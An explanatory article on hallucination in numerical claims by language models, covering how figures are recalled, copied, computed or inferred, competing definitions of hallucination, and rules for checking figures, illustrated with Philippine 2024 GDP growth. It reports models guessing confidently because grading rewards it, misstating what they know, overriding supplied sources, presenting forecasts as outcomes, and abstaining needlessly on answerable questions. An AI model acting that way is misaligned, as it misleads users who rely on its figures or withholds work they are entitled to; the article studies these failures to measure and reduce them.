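# Hallucination in numerical and empirical claims by language models: definition, measurement and the possibility of elimination

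## How a language model comes to state a figure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hallucinate when they present as fact something that is false or that nothing available to them supports. Researchers define hallucination in several competing ways. It is hard to spot in empirical claims, which are statements whose truth depends on the world or on a body of data. These include growth rates, counts, comparisons between two groups, and conclusions drawn from a table of results. "The economy grew by 6%" and "the economy grew by 5.7%" are equally fluent, so a reader without the statistics at hand cannot tell from the wording which one to trust.

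### From text to answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The surrounding software writes an answer by sampling, which means that it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "In 2024 the Philippine economy grew by" and the model gives the token "6" a probability of 15%. Then about one answer in seven will continue with a 6 and be wrong, even if all the others are right.

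Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but this doesn't always help much. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, for past growth rates of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces). At a temperature of zero, a simple model would always pick the likeliest token, but the average standard deviation of Claude's answers for a given quarter only fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Even with no randomness, a model gives the same false figure every time if the likeliest token is false.

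The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The model picks up figures as a by-product of learning to predict the sentences that contain them. The collection ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, could reproduce the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on certain dates and US unemployment rates to a tenth of a point. They found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

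In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the same parameters further, using example answers and scores from people or other programs, so that the model follows instructions and answers questions instead of just continuing text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that this extends the period a model has facts about, while Crane and colleagues say a small amount of later information may enter through the people involved.

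Post-training affects how often a model abstains, or declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. They attribute such errors partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". If a model has a one-in-five chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so optimizing for the score favours guessing.

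A model's own report of what it knows is also a poor guide to when it should abstain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about dated US economic facts, using controls to limit the benefit of lucky guessing (chance accuracy is about 27%). OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the correct value 76% of the time but claimed to know the answer for only 38% of the facts, and it was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B overclaimed instead. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it continued to claim knowledge of facts up to early 2023. The mismatch between knowledge and claims is more informative than the accuracy figures, which probably overstate the models' knowledge because choosing among four values is easier than producing one unaided.

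Retrieval and tool calls let a model work from more than its parameters. In retrieval, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the text that the model continues. In a tool call, the model writes output in a fixed format that triggers another program, such as a calculator or a database query, and the result goes back into the text.

### The parts of a numerical claim

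*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 to illustrate the problem. The official figure is 5.7%, but a model in this hypothetical example gives it as 6%. This shows how much a model has to get right to state one figure correctly.

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes storing each official figure as a record with separate fields for what it measures, whom it concerns, the time, the value, the unit and further details such as the dataset version. A figure in an ordinary sentence also has an entity, a quantity, a period, a unit, a value and a source, but speakers usually leave some of these out. For example, "The Philippines grew 5.7% in 2024" omits the source, and the listener has to assume that the quantity is GDP adjusted for inflation.

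Each part has similar alternatives, and picking the wrong one gives a real figure for a different question. The sector and 2023 growth rates in the table come from the Asian Development Bank's *Key Indicators for Asia and the Pacific 2025* (2025), the rate at current prices from FocusEconomics' *Economic Growth in Philippines*, and the fourth-quarter rate from Malaya Business Insight (2025).

| Part | In the example | A near neighbour |
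|---|---|---|
| Entity | The whole Philippine economy | Its services sector: 6.7% |
| Quantity | Growth of GDP at constant prices | Growth of GDP at current prices, inflation included: 8.8% |
| Period | Calendar year 2024 | 2023: 5.5%; fourth quarter of 2024: 5.3% |
| Unit | Percent | Percentage points: growth was 0.2 points higher than in 2023 |
| Value | 5.7 | 6 |
| Source | National statistics, as revised in April 2025 | First release, January 2025: 5.6% |

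The source matters because official figures change. On 30 January 2025 the Philippine Statistics Authority (2025) put GDP growth for 2024 at 5.6%. On 3 April it raised the figure to 5.7%, according to the Reuters report *Philippines revises Q4 2024 GDP up to 5.3% y/y* (Flores, 2025). An answer of 5.6% therefore matched the official figure in February but not in May. Such revisions are routine, though some quantities are revised more often than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports an average of 10.3 revisions for each observation of US real GDP, against 1.9 for the unemployment rate.

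The 6% could come from several places. The government had assumed growth of 6 to 6.5% for the year. The World Bank's press release *Philippines’ Economy Maintains Strength Amid Global Geopolitical Tensions* (December 2024) lowered the 2024 forecast from 6.0% to 5.9%, so 6.0% had circulated as a forecast before anyone could know the outcome. The 6% could also be 5.7% rounded up, which some readers would accept and others would not.

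### Four routes to a figure

A language model can obtain a figure in four ways: recalling it from training, copying it from a source, computing it from data, or inferring it from some analysis. Each is prone to different errors.

Recall works best for large models and for facts that many documents repeat. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve in the size of the model and the frequency of the topic in its training text. At the bottom of the curve, models make up answers that follow a template. Quality then improves steadily before levelling off. The paper tested references to scholarly papers, so applying its finding to economic statistics is an extrapolation, but the results of Crane and colleagues look similar. For quarterly US figures from the 2010s, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a typical error of 0.07 percentage points on the unemployment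 rate and 1.07 points on GDP growth, which varies much more from quarter to quarter.

A model can also blend figures when it recalls them. When Crane and colleagues asked for revised GDP growth and modelled the answers as a weighted average of the first and the revised releases, the first release received about 41% of the weight. Such a blend may be a number that no statistical agency published. In other cases, a model recalls the right value but assigns it to the wrong period. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a model that correctly remembered which song reached number one on the Billboard chart but gave the wrong date. Models recall sources even less reliably. *EconCausal* (2025) tested whether 19 models could name the study behind an economic finding without searching. Closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) got the title, journal and at least one author right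 22.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% for open models.

A model's training cutoff can also lead it to state a forecast as an outcome. GPT-5's reported cutoff is September 2024, four months before the Philippines published any growth figure for that year. Without retrieval, GPT-5 therefore has no outcome to recall, only the forecasts and targets in its training text, many of them near 6%. The useful response would be to abstain or to label the number a forecast. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that when models made predictions, confidently wrong recall of nearby facts did more damage than missing recall.

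A model can copy the wrong figure even from a text that contains the right one, because other numbers usually appear near it. The Philippine Statistics Authority's release of January 2025 gives growth of 5.2% for the fourth quarter of 2024 and 5.6% for the full year in a single sentence. A GMA News report on the 2025 results gives 4.4% for 2025, followed closely by 5.7% for 2024 and 5.5% for 2023. The first growth rate in the World Bank's press release is 6.0%, an expected average over 2024 to 2026, so a model could copy it accurately and still give a false answer about 2024.

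Sometimes a model states a figure it learned in training even though its source gives a different one, which is called prior override. Solatorio notes that models may cite the right dataset but present the wrong figure, and points to an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the source text and a model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Prior override can be useful when the source has a misprint, but it is dangerous when the source is right and the training data is out of date, which is a common reason for using retrieval.

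Computing a growth rate takes one line. According to the Asian Development Bank, Philippine GDP at constant 2018 prices went from 21,046.4 billion pesos in 2023 to 22,244.4 billion in 2024:

(22,244.4 − 21,046.4) / 21,046.4 = 0.057, or 5.7%

Dividing by the 2024 level instead of the 2023 level gives 5.4%. Using the rows at current prices, 24,313.6 and 26,446.4 billion, gives 8.8%, even though the arithmetic is correct. A model that calculates in text can also make arithmetic mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the answer is 1. Using a calculator through a tool call prevents most mistakes of this kind, but it doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong rows.

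The version of the data matters here too, because the earlier year's level may come from an older release than the later year's. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) examined 7,078 short explanations that GPT-5 wrote alongside its estimates of current economic indicators. GPT-5 stated which version of the data the estimate used in only 12.1% of them. It may have used a suitable version in many of the other cases, but a reader could not check this from the explanations.

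The fourth route, inference, covers everything that goes beyond reading off or calculating, including forecasts, explanations and claims about what would have happened otherwise. Some inferences follow directly from the data. Philippine services grew by 6.7% in 2024 and industry by 5.6%, so services grew faster. Other inferences need a model of the economy and assumptions that people could dispute. For example, Michael Ricafort, a bank economist quoted by Malaya Business Insight, said that growth would have been much faster without the price rises of the previous three years. That may well be true, but the national accounts only record growth with those price rises. A language model that repeats such a conclusion as a plain finding, or attaches a number to it, can mislead even when every input is correct.

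Forecasts have the same weakness, because a model can recall an outcome while appearing to infer it. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although its "forecasts" for past dates had matched standard benchmarks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010 but within its training period, and only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff. The most natural reading is that the model was remembering the outcomes, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that accuracy within the training period can never show whether a model is recalling or forecasting. Readers can't tell the difference from the answer either, since a recalled figure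 may come with a citation and a remembered outcome with several paragraphs of analysis.

### Why elimination comes up at all

A person who doubts the 6% can check it without knowing what happened inside the model, because the statistical record and the calculation exist independently of it. Once someone has specified the entity, quantity, period, unit and source, a short program can compare the value in the answer with the reference value, here 5.7, and will give the same result every time. Several research groups have built systems based on this kind of check.

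That is why it is reasonable to ask whether developers could eliminate the failure for such claims, meaning make it impossible within a stated scope. For most of what language models write, developers can realistically hope only to make errors rarer. Many claims that a model recalls, copies or computes can be checked against a record or a calculation, but inferred claims often cannot. For example, John Paolo Rivera, an economist at the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, said that the revised 2024 figure "confirms some resilience in the economy". Anyone can look up the figure, but no table records whether the economy is resilient.

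## Rival definitions of hallucination

An answer of 6% for Philippine growth in 2024 is wrong, but researchers could disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Their judgment might depend on whether the model was summarizing a document that gave 6%, what its training data contained, or whether the answer included "probably". The definitions that matter most for empirical claims treat a hallucination as text that departs from a given source, a plausible falsehood, text without grounding in the training data, or an assertion made without sufficient evidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out another definition, failure to match a computable function, which is also used by theorists who argue that hallucination is inevitable.

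### Departing from a source

The word "hallucination" came from computer vision. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it first described programs' useful ability to fill in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image. Researchers in machine translation later used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence.

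*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination in a summary as a span of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count. To find out how reliably summarization programs stick to the text, the researchers had trained annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination.

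Under this definition, added material counts as a hallucination even if it is true. One article about the race for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, so a summary that correctly added "2016" contained a hallucination. So did the summary by the BBC's own journalist, which also gave the year. Maynez and colleagues called such cases "factual hallucinations" and thought them acceptable where they improved the summary. They were rare, because over 90% of the material that the summaries added from outside the article was wrong. The distinction between true and false additions probably matters more for today's models, which recall far more facts.

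Ji and colleagues extended the idea to other tasks, defining hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In one of their examples, the source is a table that gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18 wins and 5 losses, and the generated report gives it as 18 and 4. They also count it as hallucination when a model recites somebody's real phone number from its training data, because the number was not in the source.

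This definition suits summaries and reports on data, because an evaluator needs only the source and the answer. It is much less suited to a question typed into a chatbot with no document attached. Ji and colleagues noted that question answering had no standard definition of hallucination yet, and that researchers in that field mostly treated world knowledge as the source. With world knowledge as the source, an unfaithful answer is the same as an incorrect one.

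### Plausible falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They divide all plausible strings of text into valid strings, which include "I don't know", and errors. Errors can be of any kind, including the misspelling "Greatings", but only those that contain a plausible falsehood are hallucinations. The definition suits their goal of proving lower bounds on how often a model errs, because the proof requires only a distinction between valid and invalid text, regardless of where the text came from.

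Requiring a hallucination to be "plausible" excludes very little, however. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out that current models are so fluent that nearly everything they write is plausible. They instead define a hallucination as an incorrect response that does not express uncertainty. They draw the line there because an answer such as "It may have been 6%, but I'm not sure" warns the reader to check the figure, while a bare "6%" gives no warning.

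Most of the field does not distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, although researchers seem to want the distinction. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations that check only whether an answer is accurate.

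Kim and colleagues then split hallucinations by whether the model can produce the right answer. Suppose a model says 6% when the correct figure is 5.7%. The evaluator asks the same question in about ten other wordings, without adding hints. If any of them yields 5.7%, the error is a "semantic illusion", and a change of prompt may fix it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", and fixing it probably requires outside information. The label depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries, since one more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse.

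### Grounding in the training data, or in evidence

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that hallucination should be defined as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, rather than as false output. They call the truth of a claim "factuality". If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the claim is false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

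The separation is meant to match problems with remedies. A model that invents things can learn to abstain, but that does not help a model whose information is out of date, which needs new information.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contains. *HalluLens* assumes that it includes Wikipedia, and tests for invention by asking about things that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for the usual collections of factual questions, nobody has generally established whether the answers were in the training data. The definition also excludes errors copied from bad data, because Bang and colleagues exempt any text that some part of the training data supports. Web text contains many first-release figures that have since been revised, and many careless articles that report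 a forecast as a result.

Kalai and colleagues observe that their bounds also apply to this rival definition if all the training data is true, since a false claim cannot be grounded in true text. Real training data contains falsehoods, so a false claim can be grounded in it and count as a hallucination under only one of the two definitions.

The fourth definition, from Hintsanen's *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026), concerns evidence more generally. A system hallucinates when it presents an answer that comes only from patterns learned in training as if it were backed by supplied data, retrieved passages, citations or explicit computation. Both kinds of answer have their uses. Hintsanen wants to use this distinction to decide whether to release an answer.

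One of Hintsanen's tests shows how much this definition differs from one based on truth. Three older OpenAI models received 100 general-knowledge questions with no supporting text, and any response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. Without instructions to abstain, all three models answered every question, so their hallucination rate was 100% regardless of how many answers were true. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* includes a related test of how a model handles a value missing from a supplied document. The document can't support any number the model gives for that value.

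*Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of assertion, on which people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. The second condition matters for figures. Good evidence for 5.7% exists in Manila, but a model that produces 5.7% without any connection to that evidence fails it. A designer can adapt the rule without deciding whether models believe anything, by requiring that the evidence be on record and that the answer come from it.

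### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers sort hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't all define the terms the same way, so a reader who learned them from one paper can easily misunderstand another. Suppose a user supplies a table containing only Philippine growth for 2024, and the model writes "5.7%, up from 5.5% in 2023". The 2023 figure is correct but isn't in the table.

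| Authors | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | "Up from 5.5% in 2023" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the document | Adds material that a reader can't infer from the document | Extrinsic, but factual |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic, on a literal reading |
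| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the prompt | Contradicts the training data or reality | Neither |

The literal reading of Bang and colleagues relies on their remark that intrinsic hallucinations include content the input does not support. They might well not apply that remark to a helpful addition like this one.

Later papers use "extrinsic hallucination" in different senses. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the older sense, in which an extrinsic hallucination goes beyond the input, and adds that whether this is a fault depends on the task. In translation, any addition is unwanted. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines "extrinsic" in relation to the training data, as Bang and colleagues do. So a developer who reports fewer extrinsic hallucinations may mean that the model adds less to the documents it is given, or that it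 makes up fewer facts when it has no document.

### An attempt at a single definition

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) begins with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination, but someone who works on general question answering might not.

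Their solution is to make evaluators state their assumptions. An evaluator has to name a reference world W, which fixes what is true, a view, which is the part of W that the model can see, and a conflict policy P, which determines which source wins when two disagree. Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in y. A truth function T then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and y hallucinates if and only if

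T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

An answer of 5.7% for Philippine growth is a hallucination if W is a supplied table that misprints the figure as 7.5% and the policy is to give the table priority, but not if W is the national statistics as of April 2025.

This is good advice for anyone designing a test, but the definition covers less than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that it subsumes the earlier ones. It labels a claim "unknown" if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and counts only false claims as hallucinations. It therefore excludes what Maynez and Ji call extrinsic hallucinations, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues do stipulate this in their summarization example. The definition also excludes true guesses made without evidence. Their framework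 unifies definitions that compare a claim with some record of the truth, but it doesn't address whether the model had any reason to make the claim.

### Errors that resemble hallucinations

A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and says another in order to deceive. None of the four definitions mentions intention, so a deliberate falsehood could satisfy them too, and an evaluator who sees only the answer can't tell whether a falsehood was deliberate. An answer is harder to classify when the model has some internal sign of its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. Liu and colleagues call this an incentive error and want to keep it separate from hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues treat it as a central case of hallucination. The formula above doesn't resolve this disagreement because it refers only to the claims in the output, not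 to their cause.

Authors also disagree about whether arithmetic slips, such as the 5.4% that comes from dividing by the wrong year's GDP, are hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues treat the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a category of "reasoning-driven hallucinations" for logical and mathematical failures, which includes 1,946 of the 1,985 wrong outputs on a mathematics test. This stretches the word to cover nearly every mistake in mathematics. The 5.4% differs from an invented figure because the slip starts from real data and goes wrong at a step that anyone can find and redo.

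Researchers disagree about outdated facts in the same way as they do about the Olympics example. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) lists reproducing outdated facts as a form of hallucination, which Bang and colleagues expressly deny. The wording matters too, because "growth was 5.6%, according to the January 2025 release" stays true after the revision, but "growth was 5.6%" does not.

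When a model misreads a question, the wording of its reply can also determine whether the reply is false. A model asked about growth in the whole of 2024 might reply "5.3% in the fourth quarter of 2024", which is true but answers a different question. If it replied only "5.3%", that would be false as an answer to the original question. Liu and colleagues would probably classify the first reply as a failure to follow instructions, while Bang and colleagues describe misunderstanding the input as a source of intrinsic hallucination.

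Finally, a model may faithfully repeat a wrong source. If the table wrongly gives 7.5% and the model answers "7.5%", the answer is false, but the error came from the table. Attributing the figure again changes the claim, and "the table gives 7.5%" is true.

### The dispute over the word

Some people would rather drop the word "hallucination". *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "confabulation" for false content stated confidently. The term also includes output that diverges from the input or contradicts something the model wrote earlier, so it covers several of the old definitions. A footnote reports the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. But "confabulation" has much the same problem, since it is a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage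 tell to fill gaps in memory.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that both lying and hallucinating require some concern with the truth, which language models lack. They prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, which is text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims, and they apply this label only on the more controversial assumption that ChatGPT has intentions.

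The term "bullshit" isn't much help in counting errors. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces a passage from Frankfurt in which bullshit need not be false. If the label describes how a model produces text, it applies as much to a correct 5.7% as to an incorrect 6%.

### Six hard cases

Naming the failure directly is clearer for empirical claims. A false assertion states something untrue as fact. An unfaithful assertion departs from the source that the model was given or told to use. An unsupported assertion states something as fact without adequate evidence, whether or not it is true. The training-data definition covers a special case of unsupported assertion, with an unusual standard for what counts as evidence.

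The table applies the four definitions to answers about Philippine growth in 2024, for which the reference value is 5.7%. "Yes" means the answer is a hallucination under that definition.

| Case | Plausible falsehood | Departs from a given source | Inconsistent with training data or input | Lacks sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess: with no source, and no outcome in its training data, the model answers "5.7%" | No | No, there is no source | Yes | Yes |
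| Faithful copy: the supplied table misprints 7.5% and the model answers "7.5%" | Yes | No | No | No, unless there was reason to doubt the table |
| True answer against the table: same misprint, but the model answers "5.7%" from memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the table counts as evidence |
| Last year's figure: asked in 2026 for the latest annual growth, a model trained to mid-2025 answers "5.7%", though growth in 2025 was 4.4% | Yes | No, there is no source | No | Yes |
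| Marked guess: with no source, the model answers "perhaps 6%, but I'm not sure" | No | No, there is no source | Unclear | No, though Hintsanen's test would count it |
| Needless abstention: the supplied table has 5.7% and the model answers "I don't know" | No | No | No | No |

No two columns are the same, so a system can avoid one kind of hallucination and still produce many of another. A program that only copies numbers from tables never makes an unfaithful assertion, but it repeats any errors in the numbers it copies. A model with a perfect memory that ignored its documents would make no false assertions, but it would be unfaithful whenever a document was wrong.

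Ren's experiments come close to the first of these. Ren edited tables to conflict with what models had learned in training, then asked questions about them. Ren's system, which labels an answer verified only if a chain of proof connects it to the table, followed the table every time. Anthropic's Sonnet model, with the same tools but no proof requirement, followed it 80 to 90% of the time. Sonnet's departures from the table are cases of prior override, and they are failures if the task is to report what the table contains. But some of them would have been more useful than the table's answers to someone who wanted to know about the world and did not know about the edits.

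As the last row shows, none of these definitions measures usefulness. A system that always abstains is free of all four kinds of hallucination but has a coverage of zero. Less extreme over-abstention occurs in practice. When Hintsanen told GPT-4o to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it also abstained on one of the ten questions it had enough evidence to answer.

Kim and colleagues say that abstentions are not hallucinations, but their formal labels can count them as such because the labels apply to questions instead of single answers. If a model abstains on the original wording of a question but answers another wording correctly, the question gets the label "semantic illusion", which they count as a hallucination. Under the same rules, a confident false answer is not a hallucination if no wording gets a correct answer and one gets "I don't know". Counting false assertions therefore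 requires checking the individual answers as well as the labels.

### Truth or support

The best reason for defining hallucination by truth is that users need true claims. A company that budgets for 7.5% growth because of a wrong figure loses the same money whether the error began in the model or in the table the model read. Developers also cannot lower a standard of truth to suit themselves, as they could lower a standard of evidence by accepting weaker evidence.

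The main objection is that a system usually has no access to the truth beyond its evidence when it answers. Bang and colleagues write that judging factuality requires an oracle outside the model, and that people may dispute what the oracle should be. An answer's status can also change when the model hasn't, as when the Philippine revision of April 2025 made 5.6% wrong. A lucky guess also counts as much as a careful calculation. This affects error rates less than it might seem, because luck tends to even out over many questions, but it still matters to a person relying on one answer.

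In practice, an evaluator who wants to measure truth has to compare answers with a chosen record. Liu and colleagues accept this for open-ended questions. They recommend a bounded reference with a stated version, and they speak of consistency with that reference instead of absolute truth. Truth and faithfulness then differ only in which record is used, although the evaluator's record may still be better than the one the model had.

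The best reason for defining hallucination by support is that a system can check support before it answers. If the evidence and the rules of inference are on record, a program can block any claim that does not follow from them, and an outsider can repeat the check later. This makes it possible to give a support guarantee, which is a proof that no claim is labelled "verified" unless it follows from recorded evidence and accepted rules. Ren offers such a guarantee but states that it does not cover corrupted source data that passes the system's checks, and nobody can offer a comparable proof that every source is right.

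One objection is that a well-supported claim can be false, like the faithful copy of the misprint. Another is that somebody has to decide how much evidence is sufficient, and simple measures of it can be badly wrong. Hintsanen built a gate that scored each answer on whether repeated attempts agreed, whether the answer survived rewording, and how many of its words appeared in the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the gate let through hallucinations on 70% of the questions for GPT-4o. The model had picked one source and repeated it consistently, so its answers scored high even though the other source contradicted them.

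A strict standard of support also has drawbacks. If memory never counts as evidence, a model that correctly recalls the capital of France is hallucinating, and a system that follows this rule has to look up every claim or abstain. That may be reasonable for a growth rate in a budget document, where the figure matters and is easy to look up, but few people would accept it in ordinary conversation.

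## When a figure or a conclusion from data counts as wrong

If a model answers that Philippine growth in 2024 was 6% and the reference value is 5.7%, an evaluator has to decide whether the difference is an error or acceptable rounding. Solatorio gives four rules for deciding this, meant for a system that checks each figure before displaying it. Let *a* be the number in the answer, converted to the unit of the official record, and *r* the reference value.

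- Exact match: *a* = *r*.
- Rounded match, to *d* decimals: round<sub>d</sub>(*a*) = round<sub>d</sub>(*r*).
- Scale alias: *a* × *s* = *r* for some multiplier *s* on an approved list, such as 1,000 for "thousand" or "K".
- Tolerance with a qualifier: |*a* − *r*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*r*|), and the answer contains an approved word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin in proportion to *r*.

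The system's operator chooses which rules to allow, and a figure passes if it satisfies at least one of them. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, rounding to one decimal place for growth rates, and tolerances for journalism. The table shows which answers pass when the reference value is 5.7.

| Rule | "5.7%" | "6%" | "6.0%" | "about 6%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | No | No | No |
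| Rounded to one decimal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rounded to a whole number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale alias (1,000) | No | No | No | No |
| Tolerance, δ = 0.5 | No, there is no qualifier | No, there is no qualifier | No, there is no qualifier | Yes |

Many readers would see a difference between 6% and 6.0%, because the extra digit implies that growth was between 5.95% and 6.05%. The formulas treat the two as the same number.

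The rounding rule has a more serious weakness. It rounds both the answer and the reference value, so at whole-number precision it also accepts 5.6%, the superseded first estimate, and even 6.4%. A better rule would round only the reference value, to as many decimals as the answer shows. "6%" would then pass, because 5.7 rounds to 6, but "5.6%" and "6.0%" would fail. The alias rule, which matches "12K jobs" to a record of 12,000, also wrongly accepts "12 jobs" because its formula doesn't require the "K".

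Exact matching can be too strict. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's database listed the growth rate as 5.69201612823412%, so the program put a warning on the model's answer of 5.69%. The model's sentence also wrongly described growth in 2024 as "projected", although the figure was a published outcome, but the program did not check for that kind of mistake.

### Errors that no tolerance catches

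Suppose a model says that the Philippine economy grew by 5.6% in 2024. That matches the first official estimate, but 5.6% was also the growth of industry that year and the official growth rate for 2023 until the Philippine Statistics Authority lowered it to 5.5%. The number alone can't show which of these the model reproduced. A margin wide enough to accept "about 6%" for 2024 would also accept "about 5.5%", the revised rate for 2023. A narrower margin could exclude the revised rate, but not the industry figure or the original 2023 rate, since both are exactly 5.6%.

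Solatorio's formulas compare only the numbers, their units and the qualifier. If a model writes "growth in 2023 was 5.7%" but links the number to the record for 2024, the claim passes as long as the number matches that record. To catch this error, a program would also have to work out which year, place and quantity the sentence refers to and compare them with those in the record.

A claim can also be wrong because it confuses percentage points with percent. Philippine growth rose from 5.5% in 2023 to 5.7% in 2024, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or 3.6% of the earlier rate. "Growth rose by 0.2%" has the right digits, but taken literally it means a rise from 5.5% to 5.511%. Another error is to use the wrong denominator. If a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 570 have jobs and 30 are looking for one, its unemployment rate is 30/600, or 5%. Giving the rate as 3% would be wrong, even though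 3% of the town's adults are unemployed.

### When the reference value changes

Statisticians may revise official growth figures, as they did for 2024, when they receive more complete data after the first release. De Leon (2026) reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* that the statistics agency had cut its estimate of growth for the third quarter of 2025 from 4% to 3.9% for this reason. An answer of 4% then no longer matched the official figure, although actual growth in that quarter had not changed.

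An evaluator can deal with this by putting a date in the question. The answer to "What did the agency first report?" never changes, but the answer to "What is the latest estimate?" has to be kept up to date. If a test written in March 2025 gave 5.6% as the correct growth rate for 2024, then by May it would have penalized a model for looking up the current figure and rewarded it for recalling the old one. Sometimes a user needs the old figure. According to De Leon, the 4% estimate had already hurt business confidence, so an explanation of that reaction should quote 4%.

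When a claim contains several figures, an evaluator has to decide how many must be right. *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025* (Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy, 2025) describes a fact-checking program that labels a claim true if the evidence confirms at least 75% of its numerical and causal content. A sentence with three correct figures and one wrong one could count as true. The program labels mixed cases "conflicting" in Spanish but "false" in Arabic, following the habits of the fact-checkers behind its training data. Scoring each figure separately avoids both passing wrong figures as true and labeling mixed cases differently across languages.

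### Results that a model computes

A count, average or ranking has no reference value until the meaning of the question is settled. In January 2025, the Philippine Statistics Authority listed the main contributors to growth in the fourth quarter of 2024 as trade (which grew 5.5%), finance (8.5%) and construction (7.8%). A model asked which of them did best could answer finance, because it grew fastest. It could also answer trade, which the agency listed first, presumably because a large industry can add more to GDP even if it grows more slowly. Both answers are defensible, so a fair test has to state whether "best" means the fastest growth or the largest contribution to GDP growth.

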